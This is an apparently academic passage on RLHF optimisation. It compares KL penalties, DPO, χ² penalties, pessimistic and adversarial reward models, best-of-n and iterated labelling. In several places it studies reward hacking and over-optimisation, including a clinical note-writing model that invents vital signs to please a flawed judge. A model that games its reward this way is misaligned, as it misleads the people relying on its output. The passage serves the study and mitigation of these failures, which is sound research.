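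Those systems use automatic checks, but NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) removes the KL term throughout its RL training, including an RLHF stage that uses a learned reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) does the same with a reward model that writes out its judgement.

| Recipe | Reward | β | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euston | Correct answer | 0.001 | Freedom to move away from the reference |
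| DAPO | Correct answer | 0 | Long reasoning needs a large change |
| Aryabhata 2 | Correct answer and format | 0 | Not enough memory |
| Nemotron-Cascade 1 and 2, RLHF stage | Learned reward model | 0 | Simpler objective |

Some large training recipes, including DeepSeek-R1's, keep the KL penalty, while others drop it, according to Mittal and colleagues. They note that most of the interest in penalties concerns tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. On mathematics with checkable answers, their experiments and those of Shah and colleagues both gave better results with smaller β. This fits the view of the penalty as a safety margin, which can be small when the reward is reliable.

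If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). This factor is about 70 billion at β = 0.04 and has more than 400 digits at β = 0.001. So π̂ answers correctly almost every time, even on a problem that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts, and it keeps the reference policy's correct responses in their original proportions. A developer with a reliable checker might well want that policy. Training won't reach it on the hardest problems, because it can't reinforce correct answers that it never samples.

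Without a KL penalty (β = 0), every policy that always answers correctly gets the same maximum score. Which of these policies a training run approaches depends on the initial policy and the update method.

With a learned reward and no KL penalty, the optimal policy gives only top-scoring responses, even if the reward model overrates them. NVIDIA's developers presumably didn't want that policy, so the RLHF stage has to end well before reaching it. The length of the run then limits optimisation in place of β, as in the idealised steps where β equals c/k. For such a model, the final divergence from the reference and the way the developers chose the last checkpoint are better evidence of how strongly training optimised the reward than a coefficient of zero is.

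## Direct preference optimisation and the unknown true reward

Standard RLHF trains a reward model and then a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a simpler way to optimise the same objective. DPO trains only the policy, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, so it seems to have no learned reward that could be wrong.

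### Turning the formula round

The proof of optimality solved the tilting formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z, so this doesn't give the reward of a single response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and Z is the same for both. Subtracting cancels it:

r(x, a) − r(x, b) = β log(π_r(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π_r(b|x) / π_ref(b|x)).

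In the three-response example with the true reward and β = 1, tilting raises the probability of B from 0.39 to 0.638 and lowers that of A from 0.60 to 0.361. The log ratios of tilted to original probability are 0.49 for B and −0.51 for A. They differ by 1, which is the true reward gap between B and A.

DPO defines the implicit reward of a policy as

r̂_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

and fits it to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, minimising

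−Σ log σ(r̂_θ(x, preferred response) − r̂_θ(x, rejected response)).

This is the loss for an ordinary reward model, with the log ratio in place of the reward network's score. Training only requires the probabilities of responses already in the dataset, so it never samples from the policy. Each update raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, with a weight that depends on the current gap between their implicit rewards. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the gap is zero, and 0.12 once the gap reaches 2. It never reaches zero, so training on a pair with a single label keeps widening the gap.

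### From any reward to the true one

The algebra holds for any reward function. Rafailov and colleagues apply it to the true reward r* and its optimal policy π*. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, π* and the reference policy determine the probability of every choice. Finally, they replace π* with a network and the choice probabilities with a finite list of recorded choices.

DPO would return π* if it had unlimited comparisons of all pairs, a network that could represent π*, and exact minimisation of its loss. In that sense, its target is the true-reward tilt. The same is true of two-stage RLHF, because its reward model would match r* up to a constant for each prompt under equally generous conditions.

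With finite data, DPO returns an estimate. Suppose seven of ten people prefer response a to response b. The best-fitting implicit reward gap is 0.85, the same as for a reward model. At β = 0.1, the fitted policy multiplies the reference odds in favour of a by about 4,800, the same factor that tilting by the learned reward gives.

Every policy is optimal for the reward built from its log ratio to the reference policy, so a DPO policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward. This is true even before training, when the implicit reward is zero everywhere and the optimal policy is the reference. Being optimal for its own reward is therefore no evidence that a DPO policy is good.

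An RL run can fall short of the optimal policy for a reward that developers have already fixed. DPO has no separate reward model, so that kind of shortfall becomes part of the error in its implicit reward, which still differs from r*.

Removing the RL step can still help. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, using a classifier as the known true reward. DPO achieved a higher true reward than PPO at every divergence from the reference, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's score. Since tilted policies have the highest possible mean reward at each divergence, PPO must not have reached the optimum. However, the preference comparisons used to train DPO came from the same classifier, so they were less noisy than human labels.

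Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO removes the need for a reward model to generalise from finite data to the policy's own responses. DPO does remove the separate reward model, but the policy still has to generalise. If training makes an unseen response more probable, it also raises that response's implicit reward, although no comparison has tested whether that reward should be higher.

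### When the two methods agree

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that two-stage RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and both methods optimise exactly. With a reference policy, the proof also assumes that the policy network can represent the optimum. Under these assumptions, both methods choose the most likely reward from the same set. The RL stage turns that reward into its tilted policy, which DPO finds directly. The result holds for any amount of data.

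*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the two sets differ. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and measures the penalised score under the true reward.

| | Reward model can represent r* | Reward model can't represent r* |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent π* | Both methods reach π* | DPO reaches π*, RLHF may not |
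| Policy can't represent π* | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either can do better |

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which the policy can't represent π*. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. The trained policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It can therefore raise the probability of response 1 only by lowering that of response 2, which has the highest reward.

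If nearly all the data compares response 1 with response 3, DPO correctly learns that people prefer response 1 and raises θ to match, which makes response 2 less probable. At β = 1 the policies are as follows.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, data mostly 1 against 3 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, data mostly 1 against 2 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 1.20 |
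| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

DPO ends up below the reference policy in the second row even though the labels contain no systematic error and the data is unlimited. This happens because, as Gopalan and colleagues prove, DPO fits the implicit reward that best predicts people's choices, weighting each pair by how often the data compares it. The developers' choice of which pairs to label therefore changes the policy they get. RLHF avoids this here only because its reward model can represent r*. A reward model that can't is just as sensitive to the choice of pairs, as the earlier example of three groups with cyclic preferences showed.

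Shi and colleagues argue that this trouble is likely to be more common in the policy than in a reward model of the same size, because a policy has to reproduce the tilt token by token. For the reasons given earlier, that is harder than scoring a finished response, which is all a reward model does. They tested this with GPT-2 Large and a known reward, using an online version of DPO that draws new pairs from the current policy. RLHF did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF a perfect reward model, but DPO did better when they trained the whole policy and froze most of the reward model.

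To correct the problem, Gopalan and colleagues add an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. They constrain the offsets so that they don't change which policy is optimal. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% with the offsets. The offsets might also help by compensating for noisy labels, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from correcting the problem in the example.

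### Limited data

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the methods when data is limited. They assume rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. Their measure is the true reward without a penalty. Apart from constants, logarithms and the reward given up by staying near the reference, the shortfall with n comparisons is

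RLHF: √(d_R / n)

DPO: d_P / (βn).

When the reward and the policy each have 100 features and there are 10,000 comparisons, RLHF's shortfall is 0.1. DPO's shortfall depends on the penalty strength β, and is 0.01 at β = 1, 0.1 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.01. So DPO appears to learn faster under a strong penalty and to do badly under a weak one. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF has the advantage when the reward has far fewer features than the policy.

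The dependence on the number of features is more informative than the difference in speed. If both methods use the same features in this linear setting, they have the same solution and, as Shi and colleagues point out, need the same amount of data. The fast rates for KL-penalised RLHF described earlier also shrink as 1/(βn). The two formulas differ in n because their proofs use different arguments.

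When the true reward isn't linear, the bound for RLHF gains a constant term, 2ε, that more comparisons can't remove. Here ε is the largest error of the best linear reward. The bound for DPO gains the smaller of 2ε and a term proportional to β KL(π_lin ‖ π*), where π_lin is the best policy of the assumed form. Nika and colleagues argue that developers can shrink the KL term by lowering β as the dataset grows.

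That argument holds only if the divergence stays bounded, which is doubtful. By the identity used to prove optimality, β KL(π_lin ‖ π*) is exactly how far π_lin's penalised true score falls below that of π*. As β falls, π* concentrates on the best responses. If π_lin can't do the same, the divergence grows roughly in proportion to 1/β, so the gap in score does not vanish. The bound therefore favours DPO only if DPO's policies can come close to π* at small β.

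Shi and colleagues find a case where the methods differ even though both networks can represent the right answer. The response has two tokens, and the true reward for the first depends on only k of d features. Because of this, a reward model can reach a squared error of about k log(d)/n on the reward gaps in the data. DPO can't do better than about d/n, because the policy's probabilities for the first token also depend on what the reference policy might produce next, which brings in the other features. With d = 1,000 and k = 50, the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. But the method that achieves this is hard to compute, and the bound they prove for an efficient alternative is no better than DPO's.

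Experiments suggest that separate reward models learn better from the same data than DPO's implicit reward does. In Shi and colleagues' tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model predicted preferences better, especially with less data. Swamy and colleagues found the same on summaries of Reddit posts when they trained reward models and policies from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons.

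They also trained policies offline and online, using the DPO loss in both cases. The offline version trained directly on the human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o judged the online policies' summaries to be better. Online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, with no new human labels.

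This contradicts the equivalence theorem, so one of its assumptions must fail in practice. Swamy and colleagues suspect that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network finds a good reward function more easily than a good policy. Their evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at selecting summaries as one of the same size as the policy. If they are right, the separate reward model is a useful intermediate step as well as a source of error, and removing it can leave the policy further from π*.

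### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The original DPO paper left open whether its policies could over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and 92,000 human comparisons of summaries. They trained with DPO; IPO, whose squared loss aims for a fixed gap between the two responses; and SLiC, whose loss stops widening the gap once it is large enough. They used seven values of β to produce different KL divergences, which they treated as budgets. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 prompts.

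For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate fell almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' curve for RL, d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data supports the rise and fall more strongly than this particular formula.

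At 6.9 billion parameters, runs with wide KL budgets often peaked a quarter of the way through the data and then got worse as the divergence kept rising. Every run made only one pass through the data, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline.

With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the position of any single peak is uncertain. Some of the decline could also reflect disagreement between the judge and the people who supplied the labels. But the same rise and fall appeared with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on a dialogue dataset.

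Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to responses missing from the data. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses to a prompt equal probability, and the dataset contains two comparisons of the first two, with one win each. The loss is lowest whenever those two have equal probability. A policy that gives them 1% each and the unjudged third response 98% therefore fits the data as well as the reference policy does.

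A separate reward model's score for the third response would also be a guess. But an RL run would sample that response and apply a KL penalty for making it more common, while the DPO loss does not include it. Raheja and Pochhi say that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum and not during training. They cite a theorem by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need data covering every policy that training might produce, while online RL needs coverage only of the best one.

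More recent work confirms the decline and suggests that developers can reduce it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) compares several methods on summarisation and dialogue. At β = 0.01, every earlier method over-optimised except χPO, which adds a χ² penalty. The paper's method, which reweights the comparisons by importance sampling, avoided the decline and stayed much closer to the reference. At β = 0.1 it moved further from the reference than the other methods and performed better, so its success wasn't due only to staying close to the reference.

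Developers who use DPO still have to choose β and a checkpoint, and the training loss is a poor guide to either. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found no strong relationship between a checkpoint's loss and its win rate. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward didn't predict the win rate either. To find the best policy, they had to use a judge outside the training objective, as a developer using PPO would.

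## Training against an uncertain or updated reward

Using an outside judge to choose β or a checkpoint does not change the learned reward or the form of the penalty. Other methods change one or the other. Some use the existing comparisons and train more cautiously where those comparisons provide little information. Others correct the reward model as the policy changes, usually with new labels.

### Pessimism

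A pessimistic developer scores each uncertain response at a low but plausible estimate of its reward. In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose the comparisons are consistent with any reward from −3 to 5 for C, the bad response, and the usual fit gives it 4. She scores C at −3 instead. At β = 1, the tilted policy then produces C less than once in a thousand responses, and the mean true reward is 0.64 instead of −0.01.

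If C's true reward were 4, this caution would lower the mean true reward: the ordinary tilt would average 1.47, while the pessimistic one would still average 0.64. A developer who could say how plausible each reward was would do better on average by tilting with the weighted average of the plausible rewards, as the earlier argument about estimation showed. Pessimism requires her to know only the range of plausible rewards, and it protects her whichever one is true.

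The range is hard to find, but developers can estimate it with an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The pessimistic score is the lowest of the members' scores, or their mean minus a penalty for disagreement. If three members score C at 4, 1 and −3, the lowest score is −3 and the problem disappears. But if all three have learned to score long answers highly, their scores will be similar and the ensemble won't reveal the error. The title of a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Dandapanthula and colleagues, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Developers also have to train every member and run all of them on every sampled response. The optimum is still a tilted policy, with a more cautious score in place of r̂.

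### A penalty that grows faster than KL

Huang, Zhan and colleagues penalise a policy much more heavily than KL does for making responses common when they are rare under the reference policy. The comparisons come from the reference policy, so the reward model has probably seen little that resembles these rare responses. This approach avoids estimating the uncertainty of each response.

Let ρ again be π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). With a KL penalty, the tilting formula gives β log ρ = r̂(x, y) − λ(x), where λ is a constant for the prompt. Adding half the χ² divergence to the KL divergence changes the condition to

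β(ρ + log ρ) = r̂(x, y) − λ(x).

For training under the KL penalty to make a response 1,000 times as common, the response's learned reward must be 6.9β higher than that of a response whose probability stays the same. Under the combined penalty, the difference must be about 1,006β. In the three-response example with C overrated, the two penalties give the following policies.

| β | C, KL only | Mean true reward, KL only | C, KL and χ² | Mean true reward, KL and χ² |
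|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | −0.01 | 3.3% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 89.5% | −1.70 | 6.2% | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −2.00 | 12.1% | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | −2.00 | 29.0% | 0.13 |

The combined penalty is stronger at any given β, so comparing each penalty's best result is fairer. The best result is 0.40 for KL, near β = 3.5, and about 0.52 for the combined penalty, near β = 0.25. The combined penalty also fails eventually, but much more slowly than KL.

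The optimal policy here still multiplies each reference probability by an increasing function of the learned reward, but for high rewards that function grows roughly linearly instead of exponentially, so the optimum is no longer the tilted policy.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues train such a policy from comparisons with χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), which replaces β log ρ in the DPO loss with β(ρ + log ρ) and clips very large gaps between the two responses. χPO keeps the KL term because, under χ² alone, the best policy can give some responses zero probability, and their rewards then cannot be recovered from the policy. Any positive weight on the logarithm solves this and leaves the guarantee unchanged.

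### Why χ² gives a guarantee

Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward gaps on pairs from the reference policy. By the coverage bound described earlier, r̂ can overstate a policy's reward by at most about sε, where s = √(1 + χ²). The χ² penalty deducts β(s² − 1)/2. The difference between the two is largest at s = ε/β, so after the deduction r̂ can make a policy look better than it is by at most

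ε²/(2β) + β/2,

however far that policy is from the reference. With ε and β both at 0.1, the limit is 0.1.

The KL penalty does not have this property. The earlier example of a policy that gives 1% probability to one-in-a-billion responses had s = 316, so with ε = 0.1 the bound allows r̂ to overstate the policy's reward by up to 31.6. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty for this policy is 0.015, while the χ² penalty is about 5,000.

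Huang, Zhan and colleagues use this to prove a single-policy guarantee. Pick any policy to compare with, and let C be its value of 1 + χ². Apart from constants, χPO's true reward falls short of that policy's by at most

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

Too much caution increases the middle term, and too little increases the last. Setting β to ε/√C balances them and leaves a shortfall of order ε√C. If the data covers some good policy, χPO does nearly as well as that policy, even if the data covers many other policies badly. In the harder case where KL regularization fails, no choice of β reduces DPO's shortfall faster than 1/log n as the number of comparisons n grows, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/log n and divides 1/√n by about 32.

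The developer doesn't know ε or C, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data. The constants in their guarantee grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the guarantee requires preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can form cycles, the natural goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They prove that data covering only such a policy isn't enough to find it, however many comparisons the developer collects, because she also has to know how the policy performs against its rivals.

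The table compares χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using win rates against a baseline. The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

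At their best settings, the methods differ by no more than the standard errors of one to two points. A bad setting hurts χPO far less, which matters to a developer who can't evaluate every setting. χPO can still over-optimise. At the larger β, its win rate also fell by eight points between the second and fourth passes.

### An adversary that chooses the reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, build pessimism into the choice of reward. They look for the policy that does best when an adversary picks the reward function. The adversary wants the policy to score badly, but it also pays for every comparison its reward fails to explain. In symbols, the policy maximises, and the adversary minimises,

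η [E_π r − E_base r − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r).

L is the usual loss on the comparisons, η is the weight the adversary puts on lowering the policy's reward, and "base" is a fixed baseline policy. The objective subtracts the baseline's reward because comparisons only determine differences in reward. The adversary can give the policy's most likely responses a low reward while barely increasing L where data is scarce, but it can change the reward much less where data is plentiful.

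Solving this directly is impractical for a language model, but there is a shortcut. Suppose the order of play doesn't matter, so that the adversary can choose r first. The policy's best reply is then the tilted policy for r, and its penalised score is β log Z. Writing r in terms of that tilted policy, as DPO does, makes Z cancel. What remains is the DPO loss plus

−ηβ E_base[log π(y|x)],

which is the loss for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the baseline's responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline and call the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO).

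The extra supervised loss term fixes a problem with DPO. In the earlier example, the DPO loss allowed a policy to give 98% probability to a response that nobody had compared. With the extra term, the best policy gives the two judged responses 50% each.

Changing the order of play requires a condition on the set of reward functions. For any two rewards in the set and any mixture of them, the set must contain a reward that is at least as good for the adversary as that mixture, whatever the policy. Linear rewards satisfy this condition because their averages are also linear. Huang, Zhan and colleagues object that the reward functions a neural network can represent may not satisfy it, and show what can go wrong when they don't.

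Their example is the earlier one with a safe response and two rare ones. The data can leave the developer's two candidate rewards tied. An adversary that moves first and must pick one of them is then indifferent, and the supervised loss can't break the tie, so the adversary may pick the wrong one. At β = 0.05, the wrong pick produces the same bad policy as before, which nearly always gives the useless response. If the set also contained the average of the two rewards, the adversary would prefer it. Both rare responses would then score 0.5, the same as the safe one, and the tilted policy would give the safe response 99.8% of the time.

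The original adversarial objective still has a single-policy guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the simple loss that developers would use to train a neural network.

The experimental results are mixed. Liu, Lu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses to DPO's 56% and 54% of the time. Each figure comes from 150 prompts and has a standard error of up to 4 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, RPO's length-corrected win rate was 23.3% against DPO's 21.2% for one model and 15.5% against 15.4% for the other. RPO kept the preferred responses much more probable during training than DPO did. It adds one setting to tune but needs no extra labels and little extra computation. Its optimum is still the tilted policy for some reward, but the supervised term moves it towards the baseline.

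### A pessimistic reward model without a KL penalty

A developer might not need a penalty at all if the reward model is already cautious. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* by fine-tuning an ordinary reward model. At each step, they drew 64 responses to a prompt and lowered the score of the one the current reward model rated highest, relative to a response from the reference policy, while keeping the loss on the human comparisons low. This preserves scores that the comparisons support and tends to lower scores that rest on little evidence.

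They then trained summarisation policies with PPO against the ordinary and the pessimistic reward models, with and without a KL penalty. A 32-billion-parameter language model compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
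| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward produced a very bad policy, while training on the pessimistic reward produced the best policy in the table. Adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward made the policy worse. Xu and colleagues warn that too much pessimism underestimates good policies and so excludes them from training. They think a KL penalty does this to good policies far from the reference.

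On summaries, though, the pessimistic reward beat an ordinary reward with a penalty by only 0.6 points, so it worked about as well as the penalty there. Its advantage was larger in continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, where the true reward is known. It reached 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for PPO with a penalty and 95.0% for DPO. RPO did worse than DPO on both tasks, which weakens the case for its supervised loss.

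Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee that measures coverage by how much two reward functions that agree on the data can disagree about the policy's responses. If good summaries share features that the comparisons cover well, even a policy 114 nats from the reference can get reliable scores on text that the reference would almost never produce.

Without the penalty, the optimal policy still gives only top-scoring responses, so anyone who wants a KL penalty to preserve variety would object. Win rates don't measure how varied the policy's answers are. The method also adds a training stage in which each update needs 64 samples per prompt, and Xu and colleagues tested it only on 1-billion-parameter models.

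### Caution when choosing among samples

Best-of-n has a single setting, n, which determines both how much computation it uses and how strongly it selects on r̂. In the example with C overrated, best-of-6 has a mean true reward of 0.78, but best-of-1,000 returns C practically every time and scores −2. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two roles. Their method samples from the policy that is optimal under a χ² penalty,

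π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × max(0, r̂(x, y) − λ) / β,

without any training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and uses their scores to find the λ that makes the probabilities sum to one. Then it draws fresh responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, max(0, r̂ − λ). More samples only bring the output closer to this fixed policy. In the example with β = 0.5, that policy gives C 8% of the time and has a mean true reward of 0.67, whether the developer draws a hundred responses or a million.

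In the example, best-of-n does better than this when n is well chosen, so the new method's benefit is that it doesn't require knowing the right n. The new method also has a better worst-case guarantee. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, with coverage held fixed, its shortfall is of order ε, which no method can improve on, where ε is the root-mean-square error of r̂ under the reference policy. Best-of-n has a shortfall of order ε^(2/3) even with the best n. For ε = 0.01, the two shortfalls are 0.01 and about 0.05, ignoring constants. On school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then declined as n grew, but under their method it didn't decline.

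The developer still has to choose β, and the sampling takes a lot of compute. Xu and colleagues report that the original experiments used 8,192 responses per prompt. They got a low win rate from the method with 64 responses per prompt, and left it out of their comparison because they thought so few samples would make an unfair test.

### Iterated RLHF

All the methods so far treat the comparisons as fixed. If the developer can ask people for more, she can find out whether C is good instead of assuming the worst. In iterated RLHF, which Dandapanthula and colleagues call the usual defence against reward hacking, the developer trains a policy, collects new comparisons of its responses, refits the reward model and trains again. Their examples include Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Meta's Llama 2.

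If every round restarts from the original reference policy, the optimum in round k is

π̂_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂_k(x, y) / β).

In the example at β = 1, labellers would easily notice C among the first policy's responses. Once the reward model scores C correctly, the next tilt is the true-reward tilt.

If each round instead uses the latest policy as its reference, the exponents add up, as in the staged training described earlier. The optimum after k rounds is then π_ref reweighted by exp((r̂_1 + … + r̂_k)/β), so an early mistake stays in the sum. If C scores 4 in the first round and −2 in the second, its total of 2 equals B's, and the policy still gives C 2% of the time. Restarting from π_ref would have reduced this to less than 0.1%.

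One round of labelling may not reveal every fault in the reward model. Suppose C is really two bad responses, each with a reference probability of 0.005, and the reward model scores one at 4 and the other at 2. At β = 0.5, the first makes up 80% of the policy's responses and the second 1.5%. After the developer corrects the first one's score, the second rises to 7%, and the next round of labelling reveals it.

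The process finds responses that r̂ scores too high, because the policy produces them. It is much worse at finding good responses that r̂ scores too low. If the reward model scored B at −8, the policy at β = 1 would produce B about once in 5,000 responses, and a sample of 300 would have a 6% chance of including it. The rounds could settle on a policy whose responses are scored accurately but which rarely produces the best one.

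Each round requires a new batch of human labels and another training run. Training within a round still targets a tilted policy, but the developer uses each π̂_k to learn where r̂_k is wrong and then discards that policy, which she would have no reason to do if it were the one she wanted.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues ask how to get most of this benefit from one batch of labels collected before the final training. Their method, envelope sampling, chooses which outputs to label.

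Dandapanthula and colleagues' regret bound implies that the labels should cover every policy on the path between the developer's final policy and π*. She knows neither, since the final policy depends on the labels and π* depends on the true reward. She therefore assumes that the true reward and the corrected reward both lie within some distance of her current r̂. For each response, she computes the highest probability that a tilted policy could give it under any reward within that distance. She then samples responses in proportion to these maxima, and the researchers prove that no other way of sampling has a better worst-case coverage factor.

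The maxima have a simple formula. If π̂ gives a response probability p, the worst case is that its reward is too low by some amount σ and all other rewards are right. Correcting this would multiply the response's odds by exp(σ/β), so its highest possible probability is

p / (p + (1 − p) exp(−σ/β)).

The developer sets σ using limits on the range and variance of the error. With σ = 3 and β = 0.25, a response's odds could grow by a factor of about 160,000, so one that π̂ produces once in 1,000 samples could become almost certain. The envelope therefore gives that response nearly as much weight as a common one. To sample from the envelope, the developer draws from a model trained against r̂ and keeps rare responses more often than common ones.

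In the trivia test described earlier, labelling 256 envelope samples cut the tilted policy's error rate to 2.1%, compared with more than 33% when the labels were on the original model's answers. Labelling every possible answer took 450 draws instead of more than 14,000.

The other experiment was closer to practice. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and a second model judged how complete the notes were. The judge rewarded notes for including vital signs, such as blood pressure, even when the note-writing model had invented them. A stronger model, standing in for a physician, labelled eight notes, and another model rewrote the judge's scoring guide using those labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues then trained the note-writing model against the revised judge.

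When the eight notes came from the original writer, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, and the stronger model's quality rating fell from 0.651 to 0.563. With eight envelope samples, the share was 1.0% and the rating was 0.658. The labels prevented serious harm but barely improved on the untrained writer.

Much of this benefit may come simply from looking at an optimised model's outputs, as happens in one round of iterated RLHF. Dandapanthula and colleagues checked this in shorter runs of the clinical task, with 192 notes per method.

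| Source of the eight labelled notes | Quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original writer | 0.589 | 29 | 6.72 |
| Writer trained against the faulty judge | 0.680 | 1 | 3.56 |
| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 | 4.62 |

In the note-writing task, labelling the optimised writer's notes worked at least as well as using the envelope. On the trivia questions the envelope did somewhat better, with 2.1% errors against 4.8% after 256 labels. The envelope did far better in a simulation where the reward overrated four bad outputs by very different amounts. The optimised policy concentrated on the most overrated output, so labelling its samples corrected only that error. Further rounds would presumably have found the others, as in the example with two kinds of C, but would have required more training runs.

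Envelope sampling needs two training runs, one to produce the model it samples from and one against the corrected reward. It also assumes something about the size of the reward's errors that developers usually can't verify. The tilted policy still models what training does, but regret is measured relative to π*, and π̂ is used only to look for mistakes.

### Updating the reward model at every step

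Retraining a reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, and people couldn't label responses fast enough. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which uses less compute to adapt the reward model as the policy changes. Alongside the text of a response, the reward model receives the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy's final layer computes while processing that response. Most of the reward model stays frozen, and only its scoring layer and a small component that reads the hidden states keep learning.

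These parts learn from new pairs at every step, without new human labels. In each group of responses to a prompt, R2M treats the one with the highest learned reward as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, then applies the Bradley–Terry loss. A second term spreads out the scores within a group, because responses become more alike during training and the reward model starts to score them all the same.

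Huang, Xia and colleagues report that their method's win rates are 5.2% to 8.0% higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 6.3% higher on summaries than those of the same RL algorithm with a fixed reward model, with little extra computation. They argue that the hidden states carry information about human preferences. In their measurements, pairs of responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than pairs with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. They also prove a smaller upper bound on the reward's error when the hidden states are informative, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

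The pairs contain no new evidence about what people want. In the three-response example, the reward model would rank C highest in any group that included it, label it the preferred response and learn to score it further above the rest. The hidden states might counteract this. Iterated RLHF, by contrast, corrects C's score because a person reads the response.

R2M also departs furthest from the assumption of one fixed reward, which the proof of the tilted policy requires. The objective keeps its KL penalty, and each version of the reward model has its own tilted policy. But the reward changes with every update, partly in response to the policy, so there is no fixed π̂ at the start of the run for training to approach.
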